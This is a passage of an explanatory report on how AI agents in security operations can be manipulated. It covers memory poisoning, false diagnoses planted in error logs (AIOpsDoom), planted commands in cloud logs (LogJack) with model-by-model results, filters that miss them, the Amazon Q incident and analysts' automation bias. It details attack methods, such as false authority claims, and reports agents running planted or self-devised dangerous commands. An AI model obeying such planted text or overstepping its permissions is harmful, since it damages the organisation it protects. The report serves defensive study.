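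The planted message also spread. When an agent follows the message and the system saves that session, the memory gains a second entry that supports the first. With Letta and a tuned message, 53% of the retrievals that contained the poison included both an original entry and a later copy. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries can make the instruction look like an established rule. The copies also make the instruction harder to remove, because they remain after the original is deleted.

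A fuller memory weakened the attack. In a harder version, which mixed the four types of task, the researchers first loaded about 50 harmless conversations into each memory. Agents then followed the message in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and agents using Letta never followed it. The 5.3% was for Memora, where the agent still followed the message at least once in 45% of runs, which might be enough for an attacker who needs only one wrong verdict.

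The tasks did not include security work, and the planted messages gave the agent instructions. The experiment therefore does not show how often an agent would believe a false fact about an address.

### Companies that already plant memories

Advertisers seem to have adopted memory poisoning before criminals did. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different memory-poisoning prompts from 31 companies. The prompts were in links, such as "Summarize with AI" buttons, that open an assistant with a request already filled in. Each request asked for a summary but also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Every case involved a real business promoting itself, including a security vendor that wanted assistants to treat it as an authority on security.

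Microsoft did not report how often the prompts worked, and said their effect varied between assistants and over time. A security agent that does not open such links would not encounter these prompts. But the vendor's request resembles what an attacker would want from a SOC's agent, which is lasting trust in a source nobody has checked.

Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a demonstration from the security company Forcepoint, shows how a more harmful version might work. A travel assistant reads a web page with hidden text that names a fake company as the official provider of emergency bookings, and saves this as a fact. A month later, a user whose flight has been cancelled asks for help, and the assistant recommends the fake company.

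Faizan calls the accompanying code "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario". It is a short script that uses fixed patterns to pick out the planted sentences and a keyword search to find them again. It illustrates the sequence of events clearly, but because it contains no language model, it cannot show whether a real assistant would save the claim or treat it as true.

David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that demonstrations of memory poisoning come mainly from security researchers and that attackers do not yet use it widely. This fits the published cases, although they include only attacks that somebody noticed.

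### The false scanner note

Many organisations run a vulnerability scanner, a program that probes their own computers for weaknesses. Its traffic looks like an attack, so analysts get used to closing alerts about it. An attacker could exploit this habit by getting an agent to remember that a hostile address belongs to the scanner.

Suppose that on 1 March our password guesser sends a few odd but harmless requests to the company's login page. In the browser line of each request, the guesser writes that the sending address belongs to the company's approved scanner. The requests set off a minor alert, and the agent finds no damage and reasonably closes the alert. In its summary, which the system saves, the agent writes that the address belongs to the approved scanner but leaves out that the only evidence for this came from the sender.

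On 12 April, the 300 wrong passwords arrive from the same address. The agent searches its memory for the address and finds one note, which seems to explain the attempts. It sees no successful login and closes the alert as a routine scan. Given the same evidence without the note, it had recommended blocking the address. The attacker can now keep guessing passwords, and the memory contains a second note consistent with the first.

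Faizan proposes scoring each memory for risk before an agent uses it, and his script would catch this note. It gives 25 points to a memory that no user has confirmed and another 25 for a word such as "approved", and it rejects anything that reaches 50. But an unconfirmed note about the real scanner would score the same, so the SOC can use the score to choose which notes to check but not to determine whether they are true.

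Recording the note's source would do more. The note came from a browser line sent by the address under investigation. If the system had saved that origin with the note, a simple rule against clearing an address based on its own data could have stopped the agent from using it. The software that saves the note has to attach the origin, because a model writing a summary may drop it, as happened here. The rule would not help if an intruder wrote the note from a stolen analyst account, because the record would then show a trusted source.

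An expiry date of 30 days would have removed the note on 31 March, 12 days before the attack. IT Pro quotes Kasabji recommending review and expiry for memories from low-trust sources. However, Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant a record just before it is needed, so expiry mainly stops attackers who have to wait or who don't know the limit. A copy can also outlast the original note. The second note, dated 12 April, would last until 12 May, and each new mistake would extend the claim by another month. To prevent this, the system would have to give each copy the date of the note it came from.

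A second source would probably be the best protection in this case. The team that runs the scanner can keep a list of its addresses, which the agent can read but not change. Before closing an alert as a scan, the agent checks the list, finds that the address is missing and passes the alert to a person. This works no matter how recent or convincing the note is. The second source has to be independent, and the two notes in memory are not, because one led to the other. The list also has to be complete, or real scans will cause false alarms. The check would not stop an intruder who had taken over the scanner, because the scanner's address is on the list.

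## How can automated response be made to harm the organisation it protects?

Most of the attacks described so far help an intruder because the defences do nothing. Attackers can also gain when the defences act. A firewall that can block any address could be made to block a supplier's, and an agent that can repair a server could be made to break it. To do this, the attacker has to work out what triggers the response, or what the agent will accept as a reason for a repair.

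### Making a defence allergic to normal traffic

This kind of attack predates language models. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) studied systems that, like Polygraph, automatically generate signatures for new worms and use them to filter incoming traffic. They showed that an attacker can manipulate such a system into denying service to the network it protects.

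Suppose a signature generator treats any outside computer that probes addresses at random as infected. It collects what that computer sends, looks for a recurring string, and has the firewall drop all traffic containing it. An attacker who wants to close the company's online shop can rent a few computers, have them probe the network as a worm would, and then have them send requests containing the web address of the checkout page. The generator makes that address a signature, and the firewall blocks every customer who tries to pay. The block lasts until someone removes the signature. Flooding the shop with traffic to block them would take far more computers, and the attacker would have to keep them running.

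One of Newsome and colleagues' attacks on Polygraph also made it block legitimate requests, but the blocking was only a means of protecting the worm. In an allergy attack, blocking legitimate requests is the only goal, and the attacker doesn't need a worm.

Defenders can test each new signature against a recording of normal traffic and discard any that match. Chung and Mok (2007) argue that this does not work if the normal traffic has certain common characteristics, and they devised two more advanced attacks that pass the test. If a shop records its traffic in June and adds a page in July, a signature that blocks the new page would also pass, because the recording contains no requests for that page. Updating the recording every day would still miss pages that customers rarely visit.

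The same problem can arise wherever a SOC automatically turns observations into blocks. If malware contacts a popular website as well as its own control server, a tool that doesn't distinguish between them may add both to the block list.

### Locking out the staff

Many organisations lock an account after several wrong passwords, to stop people guessing. Anyone who knows a username can therefore lock out its owner. Suppose a company with 2,000 staff locks an account for 30 minutes after five failures. An attacker with the staff list needs 10,000 attempts every half hour to keep everyone locked out, or between five and six a second. One ordinary computer can do that if nothing else limits the attempts.

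The company could instead count failures separately for each combination of account and sending address. Staff could then log in from their own addresses while the attacker's address was locked out. But a guesser with a hundred addresses would get 500 guesses at each account every half hour instead of five, so the company would need some other protection against guessing, such as a second login step.

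Blocking addresses has a similar weakness. In the login example, the detector gave the 300 wrong passwords a score of 0.91 and the playbook blocked the address they came from. If the attacker makes the same attempts from a hotel's wireless network while 200 of the company's salespeople are staying there, the block cuts off the salespeople.

The detector has made no mistake here, because the attempts really are hostile. Its score estimates the chance of an attack and contains no information about who else uses the address. Let *p* be that chance, *L* the loss that a block would prevent if the attack is real, and *C* the cost to legitimate users. Blocking is worthwhile only if:

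*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose the loss is equivalent to 100 working hours, so the left side is 91. If the attacker uses a rented server, *C* is close to zero and the company should block the server. If blocking would make 200 salespeople lose four hours each, *C* is 800 and the company should not block. A playbook that checks only whether *p* exceeds 0.8 treats both cases the same way, even with a more accurate detector, and the attacker decides which case occurs.

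The attacker has to be at the hotel, or control a computer there, because a web login needs a two-way connection. Some other traffic consists of single messages that need no reply, and the sender can put a false return address on them. If a playbook blocks addresses because of such messages, an attacker can get almost any address blocked, including that of the company's email provider. The company can keep a list of addresses that it never blocks automatically, but the playbook then won't block an attacker who gains control of one of them.

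### A false diagnosis with a harmful repair

An agent that chooses its own repairs can do many more kinds of damage than a playbook, which can carry out only the steps written into it. Pasquini and colleagues showed that an outsider can influence the agent's choice. They studied IT operations agents, which look for the causes of faults in websites and servers. These agents read the same kinds of telemetry as a SOC's agent and have similar tools.

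The researchers built a program called AIOpsDoom to automate the attack. It requires no information about the agent or the model behind it and uses only the target's public website. It first explores the site and lists the places that accept input. Then it sends faulty requests, for example for pages that do not exist, with the attacker's message in the fields it can change. It causes errors because applications tend to log them in detail, including the input that caused them, so that engineers can find the fault.

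The errors also trigger the agent. In the main experiments, more than 100 errors in a minute set off an alert, and the agent then searched the telemetry for a cause. It found the attacker's message, which offered a plausible explanation for the errors and a matching repair. In one run, the message attributed the errors to the web server and recommended an upgrade from a software source the attacker had chosen. The agent made six queries, found the message in the fifth, and adopted both the explanation and the repair. There is no legitimate reason for an error log to contain advice on fixing the error, but the agent did not treat the advice as suspicious.

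Pasquini and colleagues call the method adversarial reward-hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system finds a shortcut that satisfies its stated goal without doing the intended job. Here the attacker supplies the shortcut. The agent keeps its original task of fixing the fault, whereas a classic prompt injection is meant to replace that task.

### How often the agents accepted it

The researchers tested two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Flash, which adds workflow supervision and can take past failures into account. Each ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and managed three demonstration applications. The attacker tried to get the agent to choose one of three repairs: adding an untrusted software source, going back to a software version with known flaws, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations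 five times. The agent chose the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials.

| What varied | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Repair | Older version 93%, untrusted source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

The attack's success depended most on the application. On the hotel site, the attacker could get text into the telemetry only as part of a web address, and the address encoding garbled the message. The online shop recorded only about one planted entry for every 18 requests, compared with three for every four on the social network, but a few entries in the right place were enough for the attack to succeed in 92% of the shop's trials.

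GPT-4.1 was better at detecting that the entries looked malformed and out of place, but the attack still succeeded 82% of the time when GPT-4.1 ran the Flash agent. In another test of that combination, the agent received no alert and instead looked for problems on a schedule. It accepted the false repair in 11 of 15 runs.

The attack's success depended heavily on the wording of the message. When the researchers replaced their false diagnosis with ten well-known prompt injections, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, none worked, even in the setting that had been easiest for the attacker. In just over half of those runs, the agent identified the telemetry as malicious and suggested countermeasures. *Poisoning the Watchtower* found a similar contrast between direct commands, which never changed a label, and false claims of authority.

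An attack in these trials counted as a success if the agent proposed a repair matching the attacker's. Another language model judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 cases they checked by hand. The 90% is therefore the rate at which agents gave bad advice, which equals the rate of damage only if agents carry out their own advice unchecked.

The test also offered few alternatives to the false diagnosis. The applications had no fault when the attack began, so the only true cause the agent could find was the attacker's own requests. The agents were also not good at finding causes. On 12 tests with real faults and no attacker, Flash with GPT-4.1 succeeded in 18 of 36 runs and failed all nine that asked it to diagnose the fault. An agent that seldom finds the cause of a problem may be more likely to accept one it reads in a log. An agent that is better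 at diagnosis might resist the attack better. Newer models might too, since both models tested were more than a year old by mid-2026.

The researchers did not test commercial products. When Schneier (2025) drew attention to the study in a post on his security blog, *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data*, a reader objected that real platforms normally clean up telemetry before using it. The doubt is reasonable, and the garbled web addresses on the hotel site show that changes to the text can weaken the attack, though it still worked there in about four out of five trials. Converting logs to a common format would not remove the message if the field containing it kept its wording. Pasquini and colleagues propose a stronger measure, replacing text from outsiders with neutral placeholders before the agent reads it.

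They expect the attack to work on SOC agents too, but leave testing this to future research. A SOC agent should check its data more carefully than an agent that repairs websites, though the experiments on log summaries described earlier suggest that it may not.

### Why a false diagnosis can contain true details

The agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing than the attacker had. In the run where the message blamed the web server, the agent looked up the server's exact product and version, which the message had not given, and reported them as the cause of the errors. The details were correct, but the server's version had nothing to do with the errors.

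Pasquini and colleagues describe this as the agent putting the incident in context. This is understandable, since the agent's task is to explain a fault in one particular system. Once the message has suggested that the server is too old, it is natural to look up the server's version. Every server has a version, so the search will find one. But the version would be the same whether or not it had caused the errors, so finding it does not support the diagnosis.

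An agent could test the diagnosis by looking for something that should differ if it were false. If the server could not handle its connections, requests for existing pages should fail too. In this attack they would succeed, because many of the errors came from requests for pages that had never existed. The agent could discover this with one query, but only if it looked for evidence against an explanation that already seems to fit.

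The extra details mainly affect whoever checks the agent's advice. A report that names the exact version of an internal server looks like the result of an investigation, and an outsider would not usually know that detail. The researchers expect such details to make both people and automated checkers less suspicious, although they tested neither.

### Planted commands in cloud logs

*LogJack* examines a more direct form of the attack, in which a log contains both the reason for a supposed repair and the command to carry it out. Shah wrote 32 such messages and placed them in realistic cloud records, including application logs, error reports and software build output. Some were obvious attacks worded as system overrides. Others imitated company repair procedures, with invented reference numbers, or split the command across several lines.

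Eight models each read every message five times under each of three sets of instructions, which makes 160 trials per model for each set. The first set allowed the model to investigate and fix problems. The second told it to report its findings without making repairs. The third told it to apply any fix it found directly. The test program intercepted the commands, so none ran.

The table gives the results as percentages of trials. The first three columns of figures are for models that could make repairs, and the last is for models told only to report.

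| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Detected the attack | Issued the planted command when told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 99.4 | 0 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 88.1 | 6 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 62.5 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1 | 41.2 | 9 | 0.6 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6 | 57.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9 | 42.5 | 21 | 0 |
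| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 80 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 19.4 | 72 | 0 |

Instructing the models only to report almost stopped the attack for seven of the eight. Llama still issued the planted command in 30% of trials because it still had the tools to do so. An organisation that wants an agent only to report can remove those tools, so that it doesn't have to rely on the model following instructions.

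Six of the messages contained commands that would let an outsider run their own programs on the victim's system, which is about the worst result possible. Six of the eight models issued such commands when they could make repairs. The two Claude models never did. Firmer orders to fix things usually made models issue these commands more often. GPT-4o did so in 28 of 30 trials, up from 22, but Llama's count fell from 29 to 19, and Shah does not explain why.

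### Recognising an attack without resisting it

Shah found that a model's ability to recognise a planted message is separate from its ability to resist it. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the attack more often than any other model but issued the planted command in 8.8% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected it less often and never issued the command. GPT-4o and Devstral both detected few attacks, at about the same rate, but GPT-4o issued the command more than three times as often as Devstral.

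Gemini 2.5 Pro judged one message suspicious and removed the part of the command that would have sent data to an outside address, but still ran the rest, which changed a setting on a production system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but in 19.4% of trials it issued a different dangerous command that it had devised itself while investigating or repairing the supposed fault.

The disguised messages were the most effective. In all five trials of each, GPT-4o refused one obvious attack but followed one that cited an invented procedure. Devstral also followed a similar message every time, and its stated reason was that the logs documented the solution. It treated the log as authoritative, though anyone whose input causes an error can write to it.

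Shah also gave the models ten records with realistic errors but no planted attack. Some listed the steps engineers had already used to resolve an incident. Models that could make repairs sometimes repeated those steps or took other risky ones. Llama issued a dangerous command in 44% of these trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%, while the other six models did so in 4% or fewer. None did so when told only to report.

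Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless records as on attacks, so some of its dangerous commands in the attack trials may have had little to do with the planted messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued none on harmless records, so the planted messages probably did influence it, even though it never followed them exactly.

Shah produced *LogJack* alone, writing all the messages by hand and deciding which counted as obvious or disguised. Unvalidated text patterns determined which commands were classed as dangerous. The margins of error are too narrow because they were calculated as if the 160 trials were independent, although there were only 32 different messages. The comparison between harmless and malicious records is weaker still because it includes only ten harmless records. Large differences, such as the one between Llama and the Claude models, are unlikely to be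 due to the particular wording of the messages, but the order of models with similar scores may be.

Shah let his agents issue any command, and he tested no agent that a company uses. A production agent with fewer permissions could do less harm, so the results are best read as a comparison of models in an unusually permissive setting.

### Why commercial filters missed the messages

Cloud companies sell filters that are supposed to detect prompt injections before they reach a model. Shah ran the records through several of them. Microsoft's Prompt Shield detected one of the 32 attacks, the one that announced a system override. Google's Model Armor detected none. An open-source filter from the company ProtectAI detected one and raised a false alarm on a harmless record. Amazon's filter does not inspect what an agent's tools return, so it had no chance to detect anything. (Shah works at Amazon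 but did the study independently.)

The same filters detected the messages when Shah presented them without the surrounding log. He concludes that timestamps, service names and error codes make an attack look like routine text to a filter trained on more typical prompt injections.

Pasquini and colleagues got similar results with false diagnoses. Microsoft's filter and one from Meta missed every planted message. DataSentinel, a research detector trained against attackers who adapt to it, caught 15% of them. None of the three raised a false alarm, so their thresholds may be set to avoid bothering users.

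Neither study tested whether a filter would do better if it received each field of a log separately. Shah's result gives some reason to think it would, because separating the fields would remove much of the camouflage. But a false diagnosis resembles the advice in a genuine repair guide, and a filter that looks only at wording cannot determine whether the advice is right for the system. Shah reported the weakness in Model Armor to Google, which replied that its reward programme does not cover ways around its safety filters.

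### The Amazon Q Developer incident

In July 2025, an attacker put malicious code into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), reported the incident in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The assistant runs as an extension to Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, and the extension's code is open source, so anyone can propose a change to it.

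The attacker began with the system that builds and tests the software. AWS (2025) explains in a second bulletin that an outsider could propose a code change that, when built automatically, copied an access token from the computer's memory. The token for the extension had more permissions than it needed and could be used to alter the code. The attacker used it to add malicious code to the project, and the normal release process included that code in version 1.84.0.

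According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, an entry in a database of known vulnerabilities, the code ran when a programmer opened the extension. It was supposed to call the assistant's command-line tool, but a syntax error stopped the call from working. AWS says the error prevented any changes to its services or customers' systems. The company replaced the stolen credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

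AWS's bulletin does not describe what the assistant would have done, but Shah writes that the planted instructions were to delete stored data, shut down servers and remove user accounts. If so, the attacker would not have needed a destructive program, because the victim's own assistant would have carried out these actions with the victim's permissions.

AWS first described an attempted change that had not affected users, according to a surviving copy of the bulletin's first version, dated 23 July. Two days later it acknowledged that the code had been released with the extension. AWS said in both versions that nobody suffered damage, but it told customers only in the second that they might have the malicious code on their computers.

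Unlike in the log attacks, the attacker in this incident tampered with the assistant's software, so cleaning up the assistant's input would not have helped. The case shows how an attacker can turn an organisation's own agent against it, but because Amazon Q Developer is a programming tool, we can learn little from it about how well security agents judge evidence.

### Misused automation in 2026

Tenet's attack on a coding agent, mentioned earlier, combines several of these steps. *The firewall blocked the attack* (Churchill, 2026) describes how a firewall blocks a malicious web request and records it in full, including a hidden instruction. An agent later reads the log and obeys the instruction. Using its access to the company's account with an internet services provider, it changes the records that direct visitors and email to the company's servers, sending both to the attacker's servers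 instead. Tenet also counted 48 organisations with the same vulnerable arrangement. The count shows that these organisations were exposed, not that anyone had attacked them, though Churchill takes it to mean that the danger is already live.

A criminal group known as TeamPCP has tried something similar. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, responded to break-ins in March 2026 in which the group stole credentials for AI services. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports that the group's techniques included prompt injection against coding assistants and security scanners that use language models, but does not describe what the injections achieved.

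Mandiant's own testers got further with a company's internal assistant, which managed its source code. They told the assistant it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it access to a repository they controlled on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so the assistant could copy sensitive code there without breaking any rule about where data might go. The testers spoke to the assistant directly, which an outsider might not be able to do. But they used the same false claim of authority that worked on log records, and the harm came from permissions the company had granted deliberately.

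The runaway agent in the article's title was an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop without any attacker's involvement. It made more than 15,000 calls to other software in less than an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted business transactions. A limit on spending or on the number of calls would have stopped it early, and would also restrict an attacker who found a way to cause such a loop.

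In the most destructive case of the year, intruders disrupted the medical technology company Stryker worldwide on 11 March without deceiving any AI. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports that they probably got into the console of Intune, a Microsoft product for managing a company's computers and phones. They then used its remote wipe function, which is meant for erasing lost or stolen devices. The attackers claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* puts the number at almost 80,000, citing an unnamed source who had spoken to another news site. Stryker's medical products kept working, but customers had to order through sales representatives while its electronic ordering was down.

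The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded by advising companies to require a second administrator's approval before anyone wipes devices. Such a rule could stop a misled agent as well as an intruder with one stolen account. It might not have been enough at Stryker, where, according to the same unnamed source, the intruders used their stolen account to create a new one with the highest level of access. Unless a company also restricts who can create administrator accounts, an intruder may be able to give the second approval too.

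## Can human analysts catch a manipulated verdict, even under a flood of false alerts?

A second administrator's approval, like any human check, protects an organisation only if the approver notices when something is wrong. The most direct evidence on whether security analysts notice comes from Microsoft, whose phishing triage agent sorts emails that staff have reported as suspicious. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) measured how the agent affected the analysts who check those reports.

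### The Microsoft trial

In the trial, 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. A control group of 52 received their emails in random order and were told nothing about AI. A second group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails it had judged malicious listed first. The remaining 59 got the same order without knowing that an agent had produced it. Analysts earned more for working quickly and accurately, and a malicious email counted four times as much as a harmless one.

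The agent was right about all 93 emails in the collection, so Bono had to plant some errors. To make a false "not malicious" verdict, he took a malicious email, reversed the verdict and used the explanation from a similar harmless email. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Every queue contained one false "not malicious" verdict and one false "malicious" verdict. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" ones were correct.

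Analysts who used the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, assuming that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts read only the emails it judges malicious. With a fifth of the emails malicious and an agent that misses a fifth of those, analysts still found 3.1 times as many. In both cases, 83% of the gain came from skipping the emails that the agent judged harmless, and the rest came from its verdicts and explanations.

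To see how the verdicts influenced people, Bono had the analysts judge the whole queue. The table shows how often they were wrong.

| Agent's verdict | Wrong with the verdict shown | Wrong in the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "malicious" | 12% | 18% |
| Correct "not malicious" | 14% | 35% |
| False "malicious" | 54% | 48% |
| False "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |

A false "not malicious" verdict raised the share of malicious emails that analysts missed from 17% to 46%. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

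The agent's false "malicious" verdicts did not significantly change how often analysts called harmless emails malicious. Bono concludes that analysts did not simply accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts, and they spent about 50% longer than the control group on malicious emails. But they were not good at catching the false ones. Both groups called about half of those harmless emails malicious, so the emails probably looked suspicious to begin with.

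### Closing every email the agent calls harmless

Microsoft's product closes emails it classifies as harmless, so analysts never read them. Bono argues that the trial supports this because analysts tend to agree with "not malicious" verdicts anyway and reading the emails takes time. The argument is reasonable for ordinary mistakes. If the agent misses 20 of 100 malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of the other 80, 70 are caught, compared with 79 in the control group. That difference was not statistically significant in the trial.

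An attacker can succeed much more often than the agent's average error rate suggests by finding wording that reliably makes the agent answer "not malicious" and putting it in every email. If the trial's rates held for 100 such emails, the results would be as follows.

| Who checks the 100 manipulated emails | Missed |
|---|---|
| Analysts without the agent | 17 |
| Analysts who see the agent's false verdict | 46 |
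| Nobody, because the agent closes them | 100, unless another control catches them |

This is an extrapolation, because the planted errors were not attacks. In a real attack, the wording that fools the agent might look odd to a person, which would help the analyst. But the agent might write a more convincing explanation than one borrowed from another email. Other controls, such as software that blocks a malicious link when someone clicks it, could still stop some of the 100. Microsoft was also testing its own product, although a company would be unlikely to invent the 46% figure to promote one.

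Having people read everything would be expensive. In a batch of 1,000 reported emails with the trial's natural share of malicious ones, the agent would judge about 880 harmless. Analysts with the agent took about 1.8 minutes over a harmless email, so reading all 880 would take 26 hours. (The paper labels this time as seconds, but nobody could open and check an email's files in 1.8 seconds.)

A SOC could instead read a random tenth of the closed emails, which would take under three hours. If analysts judged them without seeing the verdict and missed 17% of the manipulated ones they read, each manipulated email would have about an 8% chance of being caught. That is poor protection against a single email, but if an attacker sent 30, the SOC would have about a 93% chance of catching at least one and could then search for the rest.

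### Automation bias, in security and elsewhere

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. The missed phishing emails were errors of omission.

Studies from other fields mostly find some automation bias, but its size varies widely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples with AI help. They abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and corrected a wrong judgement because of good advice in 29. Time pressure made the errors caused by wrong advice larger but not more frequent. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right, so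 it is not comparable with Microsoft's 46%.

Expertise seems to help people resist wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public. On easy identification tasks, the cadets' odds of following wrong AI advice were about 60% lower, after adjusting for factors such as practice scores and trust in AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The studies of experts working in their own field found much weaker bias or none.

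Microsoft's subjects were security analysts doing a security task, so this pattern would predict a smaller effect than the one Microsoft found. The setting may explain part of the difference, because the analysts were paid partly for speed, a missed email harmed nobody, and they had been told that "not malicious" verdicts were nearly always right. But working analysts are also short of time, and if they use an agent that is usually right, they too will learn to expect its verdicts to be correct.

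People were also less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work, in an experiment with 2,784 people checking AI-suggested labels described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance.

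A SOC could hide the verdict until the analyst has decided and still keep much of the gain seen in Microsoft's trial, because most of that gain came from the order and length of the queue. The trial's third group worked in roughly this way, but Bono does not report how often its members missed the planted false negatives.

### Analysts in a working SOC

A field study seems more reassuring at first. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) put an agent into a university's SOC, where it investigated alerts and drafted reports. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 real tickets. They reused some of its text in 91% of their final reports but kept its verdict in only 67%. In a third of cases, they deleted the action it recommended.

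The researchers think this eases the worry that analysts will trust AI too much. Analysts hardly used the agent until it attached screenshots of the pages it had consulted, because they could not tell from its text whether it had looked anything up. One analyst caught it inventing a suspicious web address by asking where the address came from.

However, when analysts disagreed with the agent, they usually judged the activity to be less serious. In all seven direct conflicts, the agent had called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Analysts also closed 26 of the agent's 40 "uncertain" verdicts as benign and changed only two to something more serious. The published counts imply that they accepted all 38 of its "benign" verdicts. Some or all of those verdicts may have been right, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study could not have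 revealed an attack that both the agent and the analyst missed.

Much of this scepticism came from local knowledge. Fifteen of the 26 "uncertain" tickets involved a type of web tunnel that looks suspicious but is common on a network where students run their own devices. Knowing this reduces false alarms, but it would also help an intruder who used the same kind of tunnel. The screenshots prove that the agent looked something up, but a genuine screenshot of a false threat report still gives the analyst false information.

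People who work in SOCs worry about relying too much on AI. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them from 17 organisations. Of the five risks that the researchers presented, including fabricated answers and data leaks, over-reliance got the highest rating in almost every interview. One SOC manager described how people skip reviews of a tool that works because that is easier, until the model is making decisions without anyone having decided that it should. A few interviewees admitted that they did not always check a model's output, for reasons including time pressure, tiredness and the model's fluent explanations.

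A majority wanted language models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This is sensible if analysts have time to check, but it adds alerts to a queue that attackers can also lengthen.

### Stick and the attack on people's attention

Attackers have known how to overload analysts for at least 25 years. In March 2001, the FBI warned about an unreleased program called Stick. It read the rules that an intrusion detector uses to spot attacks in network traffic, then set off false alarms by generating traffic that matched them. Giovanni explains in *Fun with Packets* that he designed Stick to exhaust the people monitoring the detector. Organisations hire just enough staff to handle a normal number of alarms, so a large number of false ones leaves nobody free to find the real attack.

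Stick could overwhelm the detectors too. Giovanni reports more than 450 alarms within two seconds, with the detector's processor at full load. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Stick DOS* (Cortez, 2001), the same author wrote that one commercial detector, RealSecure 5.5, had shut itself off during testing.

The makers of Snort, a widely used open-source detector, responded by having it keep track of connections. Tedesco and Aickelin explain in *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation* (2008) that Stick had relied on single packets that belonged to no real connection, which the new version could ignore. To trigger false alerts, an attacker now needed a computer on the target's network to reply. But some real attacks consist of a single packet, so Snort could not ignore every packet outside a connection.

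Tedesco and Aickelin proposed limiting how many alerts get through. A limit could discard the one real alert, so they set a separate limit for each step of the known routes through the network. A flood of one kind of alert then leaves room for the others, and the system counts the alerts it holds back. In their test, each limit allowed two alerts a second after an initial burst of 20. This may keep a detector from collapsing, but two a second is 7,200 an hour, far more than any analyst could read.

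### How long a real alert waits

A modern attacker can cause a delay with far fewer alerts. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a SOC where hundreds of high-priority alerts a day still need human review after filtering. Suppose such a SOC receives 24 of these alerts an hour and has five analysts on duty, who each need ten minutes per alert. Together they can handle 30 an hour, so they normally keep up.

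Let *a* be the number of ordinary alerts an hour, *f* the number of false ones that the attacker adds, and *c* the number the team can handle. If *a* + *f* is greater than *c*, a real alert that arrives after *t* hours of flooding waits for:

(*a* + *f* − *c*) × *t* / *c* hours

The table shows the results after eight hours, assuming analysts take alerts in the order they arrive. The last column shows how long the team needs to clear the backlog once the flood stops.

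| False alerts per hour | Backlog after 8 hours | Wait for a real alert | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | Little or none | None |
| 15 | 72 | 2.4 hours | 12 hours |
| 30 | 192 | 6.4 hours | 32 hours |

Our password guesser could produce 15 false alerts an hour by sending a burst of wrong passwords every four minutes, each from a different address. The calculation ignores random variation, which would cause some waiting even in the first row. It also assumes that nobody recognises the bursts as one campaign and closes them together, though a competent SOC probably would. The attacker would have to vary the false alerts to prevent that.

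Sorting alerts by severity helps only if the false ones look less serious than the real one. An attacker can make the false alerts look more serious and the real one less serious. *ALIBI* (2026), which studies how text planted in malware misleads language models, points out that analysts start with files labelled malicious and take suspicious ones later. Lowering a verdict by one level therefore delays an investigation, even if the model never calls the file harmless. In the example, if 39 alerts an hour arrive at the top level and analysts can handle 30, nobody reaches the level below until after the flood ends.

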